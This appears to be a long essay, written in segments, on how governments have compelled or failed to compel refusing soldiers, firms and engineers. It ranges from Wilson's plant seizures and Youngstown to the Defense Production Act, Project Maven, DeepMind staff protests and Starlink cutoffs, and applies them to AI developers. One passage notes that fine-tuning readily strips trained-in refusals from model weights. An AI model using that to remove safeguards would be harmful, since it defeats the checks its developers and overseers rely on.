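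People usually learned what others would do from something public, such as a broadcast or a strike call, or by meeting in one room. It helped a great deal if someone with a claim to lawful authority was still free to speak, as President Ebert of Germany, de Gaulle and Yeltsin were. They gave people reason both to refuse orders and to expect that others would refuse.

Most of these refusals succeeded, which surely isn't typical. Histories rarely mention a soldier who refuses alone and goes to prison, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data similarly miss campaigns that a regime crushed at the start. The cases are better evidence of what successful refusals have in common than of how often refusals succeed.

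Refusing orders can help or harm a lawful government. The conscripts in Algeria protected an elected president and a policy that voters had approved. The officers at the Curragh obstructed an elected government whose bill was going through Parliament, although unionists thought the government had itself broken the spirit of the constitution. In Berlin, the generals' refusal to defend the government allowed the putschists to take the city, and four days later the refusal of officials and workers had ended the putsch. The unions then stayed on strike until 22 March to press political demands, and Noske lost his post. Seeckt, who had refused to fight for the government during the putsch, became head of the army.

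## Companies that refused the state, and the laws used to compel them, 1917 to 2026

A company is easier to coerce than an army in one respect. Its machines, its stock and usually its workers stay where they are if the government removes the owner. The United States relied on this in both world wars, when it took over dozens of businesses after their owners or unions defied it.

### Plants seized in wartime

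In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways because they were too congested to move war supplies, not because they had refused to. The government ran them until March 1920. In 1918 the National War Labor Board, which settled industrial disputes, ruled that Smith & Wesson, a revolver maker in Massachusetts, could not make its workers promise to stay out of unions. The company rejected the ruling, and in September the War Department seized its plant.

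The legal basis was the National Defense Act of 1916. In wartime the president could place a compulsory order with any firm able to fill it, take over the plant if the owner refused, and prosecute the owner, who faced up to three years in prison. The government had to pay fair compensation. It ran Smith & Wesson for a few months and returned the plant after the armistice.

Wilson was just as hard on workers. On the day of the seizure, he wrote to machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, who were striking against another of the board's rulings. He threatened to bar them from local war work for a year and end their exemption from the draft, and they returned to work.

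In the Second World War, a similar board ordered Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, to extend a contract that protected the union's membership. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused. In April 1944 the Commerce Department seized the Chicago headquarters, and two soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The government returned the business after about two weeks. Avery kept refusing, so in December the Army took over Ward's properties in seven cities and held them until October 1945.

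President Roosevelt relied on a 1943 law that covered facilities for the manufacture, production or mining of things the war required. A district judge ruled that selling goods was not "production". An appeals court disagreed, and the Army returned the stores before the Supreme Court could rule.

At both companies, the workers wanted what the government was imposing. Only the owners had refused, so the government could remove them and keep a willing workforce. A government could not count on a willing workforce at an AI company whose engineers agree with their employer.

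Seizure also did little to help a company that performed poorly. The Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because its aircraft were late, installed new managers and returned it about a month later. The production problems continued, and in 1944 the Navy cancelled its orders.

### The steel mills, 1952

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally contained seven sets of powers, including those to requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labour disputes.

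In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike. A government board had recommended a pay rise, but the steel companies would not grant it unless they could raise prices. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not use the requisition power in the 1950 Act. His lawyers called that power too cumbersome for the crisis and argued that the president's constitutional powers were enough.

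In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for seven weeks.

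Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- A president who acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress has the most power, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on theory.
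- A president who acts against the express or implied will of Congress has his power at its "lowest ebb", and can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot touch.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. He knew the government's argument well, because as attorney general in 1941 he had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant.

Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, so a president could not use the Defense Production Act to take over an AI developer today. A section of the 1948 draft law still allows the seizure of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But it covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether a trained model is either. A president who sent officials in without relying on a statute would be close to Truman's position when he seized the steel mills in 1952. One who issued an order under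 the surviving parts of the 1950 Act would claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, which Justice Jackson considered the strongest basis for presidential power. The dispute would then be over whether the Act covers that order.

### Yahoo and Apple

Later governments mostly wanted data or technical help from companies, and they went to court for it. In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to hand over the communications of certain foreign targets without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that the orders violated its users' constitutional rights, but it lost in April 2008.

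Yahoo appealed, and the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day until it complied, with the fine doubling every week. After n weeks Yahoo would have owed:

Total = 7 × $250,000 × (2^n − 1)

The fines would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August.

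When a penalty doubles every week, P, the retaliation a company expects, soon exceeds any value the company could place on its limit. Secrecy also weakened Yahoo because, like General Xu in 1989, it could not tell others in its position what it had done. The public learned the company's name in 2013 and the size of the proposed fine in 2014.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, publicly from the start. It would have had to write a version of its operating system that let the FBI guess the passcode as often as it liked, which it estimated would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

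The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple replied that the Act did not let courts make a company write new software to defeat its own security, that code is a form of speech, and that the tool would not stay confined to one phone. In a similar case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge agreed that Congress had chosen not to give the government this power.

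Neither side got a final ruling. The day before the hearing in March, the FBI said that an outside party had shown it a possible way in, and a week later it withdrew the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that a vendor had been about 90 percent of the way to a method when the government went to court, and that the FBI had not properly consulted its own specialists. The FBI had therefore gone to court without knowing that it could replace the company's help in about six weeks.

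Yahoo already had the data the government wanted, and the government could not get it anywhere else. Apple's engineers would have had to write new software for the FBI. Some of them told the New York Times that they might refuse the work or resign, so the FBI might not have got the software quickly even if it had won in court.

### Drugs for executions

Drug makers refused to supply drugs for executions for longer than either company held out, and American states had no convenient law to compel them. Most executions used sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic whose only American maker was Hospira. In January 2011 Hospira stopped making it because Italy, where it had planned to produce the drug, wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital. That July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began requiring buyers to promise not to resell it to prisons. The European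 Union restricted exports of such drugs in December, and in 2016 Pfizer closed the last remaining open-market source of approved execution drugs.

The Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks executions, gives these totals for the United States:

| Year | Executions |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 |
| 2009 | 52 |
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2011 | 43 |
| 2013 | 39 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 47 |

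The drug makers were responsible for only part of the decline. Executions had nearly halved between 1999 and 2009, before they acted, and juries were handing down far fewer death sentences. The clearest evidence of their effect comes from individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, largely because it could not buy the drugs. It resumed executions after passing a law that hid its suppliers' names.

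Other states found substitutes sooner. Some bought execution drugs from a London wholesaler until Britain restricted exports. Texas and several others turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and many states kept their suppliers secret. Some tried midazolam, a sedative, and a 2014 execution with it in Arizona took nearly two hours. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

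Drug makers had little control over drugs that a prison already held. In April 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions within eleven days because its midazolam was about to expire. The distributor of another drug the state planned to use sued, saying that the state had obtained it under false pretences. A judge blocked the drug's use, the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men. An AI model already installed on a classified network is similar in some ways, although it does not expire.

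States could eventually do without the companies because executing a prisoner doesn't require rare skills. But the refusals delayed some executions by more than a decade and pushed states towards methods that courts and the public found harder to accept.

### Priority orders, allocation and penalties

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the federal government its strongest legal means of compelling an AI company, and American states had nothing like it. Three of the Act's titles survive. Title I covers compulsory orders, and Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to gather information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

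*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (February 2026), by University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, gives the most careful account of how Title I of the Act might apply to a model. Rozenshtein wrote it after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use would be unprecedented.

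The best-established power is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. If a developer's servers are full, its civilian users wait. A developer that misses a civilian deadline because of a priority order is not liable for damages. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, and they already cover software and IT services.

The president can also require any company capable of fulfilling a contract to accept it. The Act ties this power to "assuring such priority", which suggests Congress meant it mainly to help move priority orders ahead of others. Agencies have read the power more broadly. In March 2020 President Trump ordered officials to use the Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it did not normally make. General Motors delivered 30,000 of them within about five months. But it had begun work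 with a ventilator company before the order and did not challenge it, so the broader reading was not tested in court.

Under the allocation power, the president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has barely used the power since. With AI, the government might use it to reserve, for example, a fifth of a data centre's chips for military work.

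Some uses also require the president to make formal findings. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act's text applies these findings to controls on a material's general distribution among civilians, so an order for a single company's service might not need them. If it did, the president would struggle to make them while three other developers were offering to do the work.

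Deliberately disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though executives would worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that defied the court could face mounting fines like those Yahoo was threatened with.

### Contract terms and retraining

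If a developer limits military use of its model, the government could demand the same model without the usage policy, or make the quite different demand that the developer retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks.

The government would argue that changing the usage policy changes only the terms of sale, not the product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same. The allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. The company would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. This answer is weaker if the company has already relaxed its limits for one customer.

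Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the Act's regulations let the company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, and this seems right for an order that changes only the terms.

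An order to retrain a model is harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Baker replies that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court's recent decisions also favour the company. Under the major questions doctrine, which the court used against President Trump's emergency tariffs, judges doubt that Congress gave away a vast power in vague words.

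Apple's case is the nearest precedent, but an imperfect one, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in procedure. In the Defense Production Act, Congress expressly gave the president power to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. A developer could also argue that training decisions are editorial choices and that forced retraining would compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat to compel a redesign probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, and noted that it came from an administration that had promised deregulation.

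An official who wanted to remove a model's refusals might do better to demand its weights. Researchers have repeatedly removed trained-in refusals with a small amount of further training, and a government that held the weights could hire someone to do the same. Nobody has tested whether the Act allows such an order, and the company would certainly contest it and seek compensation worth far more than a licence fee.

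A developer that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and ask a court within days to suspend it. Rozenshtein suggests that the government may not need to win, because the threat alone could change what a company does. But Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

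### Whether the Act is still in force

That support matters because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to January 2026 and, in a defence law passed in December 2025, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

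President Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes that the signed law extended. The Act was therefore still in force in the first days of December, with about a week left. Congress had not yet replaced the funding law, but Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that the most likely outcome was another stopgap lasting until February or March.

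If the Act lapses, agencies cannot place new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Contracts that already have ratings continue. A few provisions never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment, but none of them would let the president force a developer to hand over a model.

If the Act lapsed, the government could still use older laws, though these suit tanks and ammunition better than software. The Act was out of force throughout the Gulf War of 1991, and President George H. W. Bush used older laws, including the surviving section of the 1948 draft law, to keep giving military orders priority.

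Congress may also narrow the Act. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to 2031 but limit Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by August. The limit might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in effect.

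### Duties to assist in China

Chinese companies have broader duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state, once it declares a mobilisation, to requisition civilian property, with compensation, and direct firms to switch to military production.

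China's mobilisation law resembles American wartime statutes more than many Western accounts suggest. The two countries differ more in their courts. Yahoo and Apple could argue their cases before independent judges, and a judge in Brooklyn ruled against the FBI. A Chinese company has nowhere comparable to contest a demand from the security services, and Communist Party officials can punish its executives in other ways.

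Even so, Chinese companies sometimes resist. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. Regulators began a severe crackdown on technology companies the following year, and Alibaba's finance affiliate later agreed to share such data. Such resistance is mostly hidden from outsiders, so the laws are a poor guide to how often it happens.

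### What an order can and cannot obtain

A government can force a company to deliver something that already exists. Yahoo had the data, Smith & Wesson had the machines, and an AI developer has a trained model and access to chips. Compulsion therefore keeps B, the value a government still gets while it switches suppliers, from falling.

Skilled work is much harder to force. Congress excluded contracts of employment from Title I, so the president can order a company to perform a contract but cannot order its researchers to stay. Wilson could threaten the Bridgeport machinists with the draft, but a president today could not make that threat without conscription, and an engineer who leaves one AI laboratory can usually find work at another. Those who stay can work slowly. Feaver's point about foot-dragging applies especially to them, because an official who can count revolvers would find it hard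 to prove that a research team could have built a better model.

Future versions of a model also depend on the developer's staff. A court could order a developer to deliver its next model on release, but would have trouble supervising which model the developer chose to train, how much computing power it gave the military version, or how carefully its staff fixed the faults that soldiers reported. The developer could also legally leave a line of business, as Hospira did.

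Perhaps for this reason, the administration has mostly used the Act to pay companies or bring them together. In June 2026 it invoked the provision on voluntary agreements so that munitions makers could work jointly on shortages (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October it offered financial incentives for oil production and refining (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. Subsidies can attract people who would rather not work under orders, but they are less likely to persuade a developer like Anthropic, which had already accepted the Pentagon's money and objected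 only to certain uses.

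## Scientists and engineers who refused military work, 1945 to 2026

Skilled employees can put pressure on their own company, or frustrate a government order, by leaving or working slowly. AI researchers learn much of what they know on the job and could not write it all down for a successor, so training a replacement takes years. Few AI researchers have the security clearance required for work on classified networks, and rival laboratories are eager to hire anyone who resigns.

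Staff may have leverage that their employer lacks or does not want to use, and they can threaten a contract that management supports. A researcher with another job offer can resign at little risk, but the resignation does little harm to the Pentagon if the new employer also works for it. The government also grants security clearances, so it can withdraw them from people it considers troublesome.

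### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the American atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could easily refute the accusation, but the intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. His cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

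In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race to build the bomb. Some colleagues who shared Rotblat's doubts told him they stayed because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no such doubts.

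On 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. An earlier version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war. It drew 59 signatures, and Szilard softened it to attract more.

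Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the war secretary then filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped people from passing it round. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer talked a colleague out of collecting signatures. Many of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb.

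The 70 signers did not threaten to stop work, and if they had all resigned that day, the Army would still have had its bombs. Physicists could have harmed the project far more by leaving Los Alamos as a group in 1943. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that it employed 125,310 people at its peak, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos and related sites. Contractors at the Hanford site kept building even though they lost about a fifth of their construction workers every month, but the project could not have replaced physicists at that rate. Rotblat did leave before the work was finished, but he left alone and was ordered to keep quiet, so his colleagues could not learn that anyone had refused.

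Few of the petition's signers continued in weapons work after the war. Some still objected to it, and many could not get a security clearance. Officials drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important", probably to retaliate.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the work, wanted software that would recognise objects in the video and a display that would show them on a map. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first wanted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, for the job but could not get a reply. Google's cloud division was looking for customers and took the job.

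Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, which helped hide its role until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and rule out future military work (Gizmodo, 2018). Nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud division, told staff that the company would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it.

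A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

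The petitioners made up less than 5 percent of Google's roughly 85,000 employees. They probably succeeded because the contract was still small and the AI researchers Google risked losing were hard to replace.

Current and former Pentagon officials feared that Google's withdrawal from Project Maven could have "disastrous effects", according to Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon*. Cukor went to Palantir and persuaded it to build the display. Palantir and several competitors then developed a pilot in about six months, less than the nine months between Google's announcement and the end of its contract. Microsoft earned about $30 million and Amazon about $20 million for helping the military identify objects in aerial footage, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*.

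Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023) questions the common story that Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril "took over" Maven from Google. A Palantir contract worth $91.2 million began only in September 2020. But Palantir did become the main supplier, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

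Manson says the technology stayed "extremely shonky" for years. Google's departure may have contributed, but the first algorithms also worked poorly with old military computers. In 2026 the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Google's engineers changed their employer's policy for almost seven years, but at most they delayed the Pentagon's work.

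After Maven, the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that first focused on humanitarian missions, partly to soften engineers' opposition, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Many companies responded by telling staff who disliked government work that they could work elsewhere in the firm. This eased some consciences but left military projects to people who were unlikely to refuse. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

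### OpenAI's staff against its board

The strongest case of staff leverage over an AI company arose from a dispute over its chief executive, not over military work. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November the company had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

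Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire all of them. Employees therefore had much less to lose by leaving, and each could sign without being sure that others would. As the count of signatures grew, everyone could see that others had signed. Microsoft also had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed their work there, while the board would have had almost nobody left to run the company.

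However, OpenAI's staff had unusual advantages. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Investors also wanted him back, whereas employees who oppose a military contract usually have both management and investors against them.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). That May about 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company's leaders to deny military users access to its technology. Months later, one employee said they had received "no meaningful response", according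 to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*.

Microsoft also dismissed protesters who opposed its sales to the Israeli military. In April 2025 it removed two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event, and in May a third who had interrupted the chief executive's speech. It fired four more in August after sit-ins at its headquarters, including one in the president's office. Microsoft could easily replace seven people. It cut off an Israeli military unit that September, but it did so after a newspaper investigation.

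### Letters and resignations in 2026

In late February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits, staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. By early March nearly 900 people had signed, about 800 of them from Google. That month more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed as individuals and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American AI and discourage open debate about its risks.

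OpenAI's management signed a Pentagon deal anyway. After at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT, Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Staff probably contributed to this change, but the boycott makes it hard to say how much.

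Google's management conceded less to employees who objected to a classified deal with the Pentagon. Close to 600 signed a letter against it in April, and the number of signatories later reached about 1,000, or roughly 0.5 percent of the workforce. Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" and told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it.

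Several employees then resigned. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, left in June. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, also left that month. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Andreas Kirsch left in October because he thought Google had too little oversight of its models in classified settings.

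Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October and urged her colleagues to "stay human". She had joined to work on AI for electrical grids. A resignation like hers does little to disrupt a military project directly.

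Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). It kept the Pentagon contract. But Liguori also published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company, and DeepMind is now looking to amend them (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

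### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in London have also tried to form a union. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for recognition that would cover at least 1,000 people, Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted.

The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). At the start of December, a formal vote covering 1,200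 people was approaching.

Even if the union wins the vote, it may not get a say over contracts. DeepMind argues that the law limits bargaining to matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also reports that British law restricts a union's influence to things like working conditions.

Some Google staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. A weaker or delayed model would hurt Google's civilian business as well as its military work, so the company would risk much more than the revenue from one Pentagon contract.

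### Whether automation weakens staff

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. CSIS notes that many other technology companies also say AI agents do most of their software development, with human engineers overseeing them. A company that needs fewer engineers may have less reason to fear losing them.

Suppose a company employs N people and needs at least M of them to keep a project going. A refusal stops the project only if the number who refuse is greater than:

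N − M

If a military project needs 400 of a company's 800 staff, the project stops only if just over half of them refuse to work on it. If AI lets 80 people do the same work, more than 720 have to refuse, or over 90 percent. Management then needs to find only 80 willing people, which is easier if it has already let objectors move to other teams.

This assumes that any employee can do any other's job. If only 20 people know how to rescue a failing training run, those 20 could stop the project by themselves, however much code AI writes. Automation may weaken mass petitions while leaving a small group of specialists at least as powerful as before.

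Staff at Google think they have lost leverage. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that falling headcounts across the industry had made it harder to apply the kind of pressure that worked in 2018. A former engineer who resigned over Maven also blamed layoffs, and said that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff once used to organise.

But automation cannot explain most of the decline, because much of the decline came before it. Google fired the Nimbus protesters and ignored the DeepMind letter in 2024, when it said AI generated only about a quarter of its new code. Managers also had other reasons to resist employees' demands in 2026. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar Pentagon terms, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing them.

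DeepMind's researchers still appear hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries about people leaving. Her sources support the union and have reason to overstate their leverage. But even they don't expect that leverage to last, and they want a union in place before the company can claim that AI could do their jobs.

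## Satellite and cloud services restricted by their owners, 2022 to 2026

A company that rents out a service over a network can take away the whole product, because its customers never hold it. A satellite company, for example, can stop a link by changing a setting. By contrast, after engineers resign, the last model they built keeps running, and Arkansas could use the execution drugs it already held.

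The owner of a satellite or cloud service can restrict it by suspending a customer's account, limiting coverage to certain places, or sending new software to equipment that the customer bought outright. A cloud company also stores the customer's files, so a customer who loses the account may lose those files too. B, the value a government still gets while it switches suppliers, can then fall to almost nothing overnight.

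### Company decisions and government orders

A company may restrict a customer on its own judgement or because its home government orders it to. The outage is the same either way, but the reason determines which suppliers can replace the company. A customer that Microsoft cuts off for breaking its rules can go to Amazon. But if the US government forbids American companies to serve that customer, Amazon has to refuse too, and the customer needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Foreign users face the same difficulty when the US government limits who may use frontier models.

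In the second case, the government has the leverage, and the company can only obey, go to court or break the law. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because a company may blame a government for an unpopular decision the company made, or a government may let a company take the blame for a decision the government made.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on coverage within hours. Fortune (2022) reported that Ukraine's government had about 11,000 terminals by mid-May. The government had few alternatives, because a cyberattack early in the war had disrupted another satellite operator.

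In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and had deactivated nothing. According to DW's *Ukraine* (2023), he said he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

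Isaacson accepted the correction. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, he wrote that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, but it did not. He also said on social media that he had wrongly believed Musk first decided on the policy that night (Fortune, 2023). So Musk declined to extend service near Crimea, and no one has shown that he withdrew it. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, thought this made little difference, since the spared ships went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

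Musk later told a conference, in September 2023, that American sanctions covered Crimea and that SpaceX could not turn on service there without the US government's approval. If that is right, the refusal was partly a legal matter. But he had first attributed it to his own fear of escalation, and nobody has produced evidence that he asked for approval.

The evidence of an actual Starlink shutdown comes from a Reuters investigation, also published in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake. Some employees were shocked, but staff complied and deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

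Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that this caused an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav to fail. Ukraine later recaptured the town and the city of Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing."

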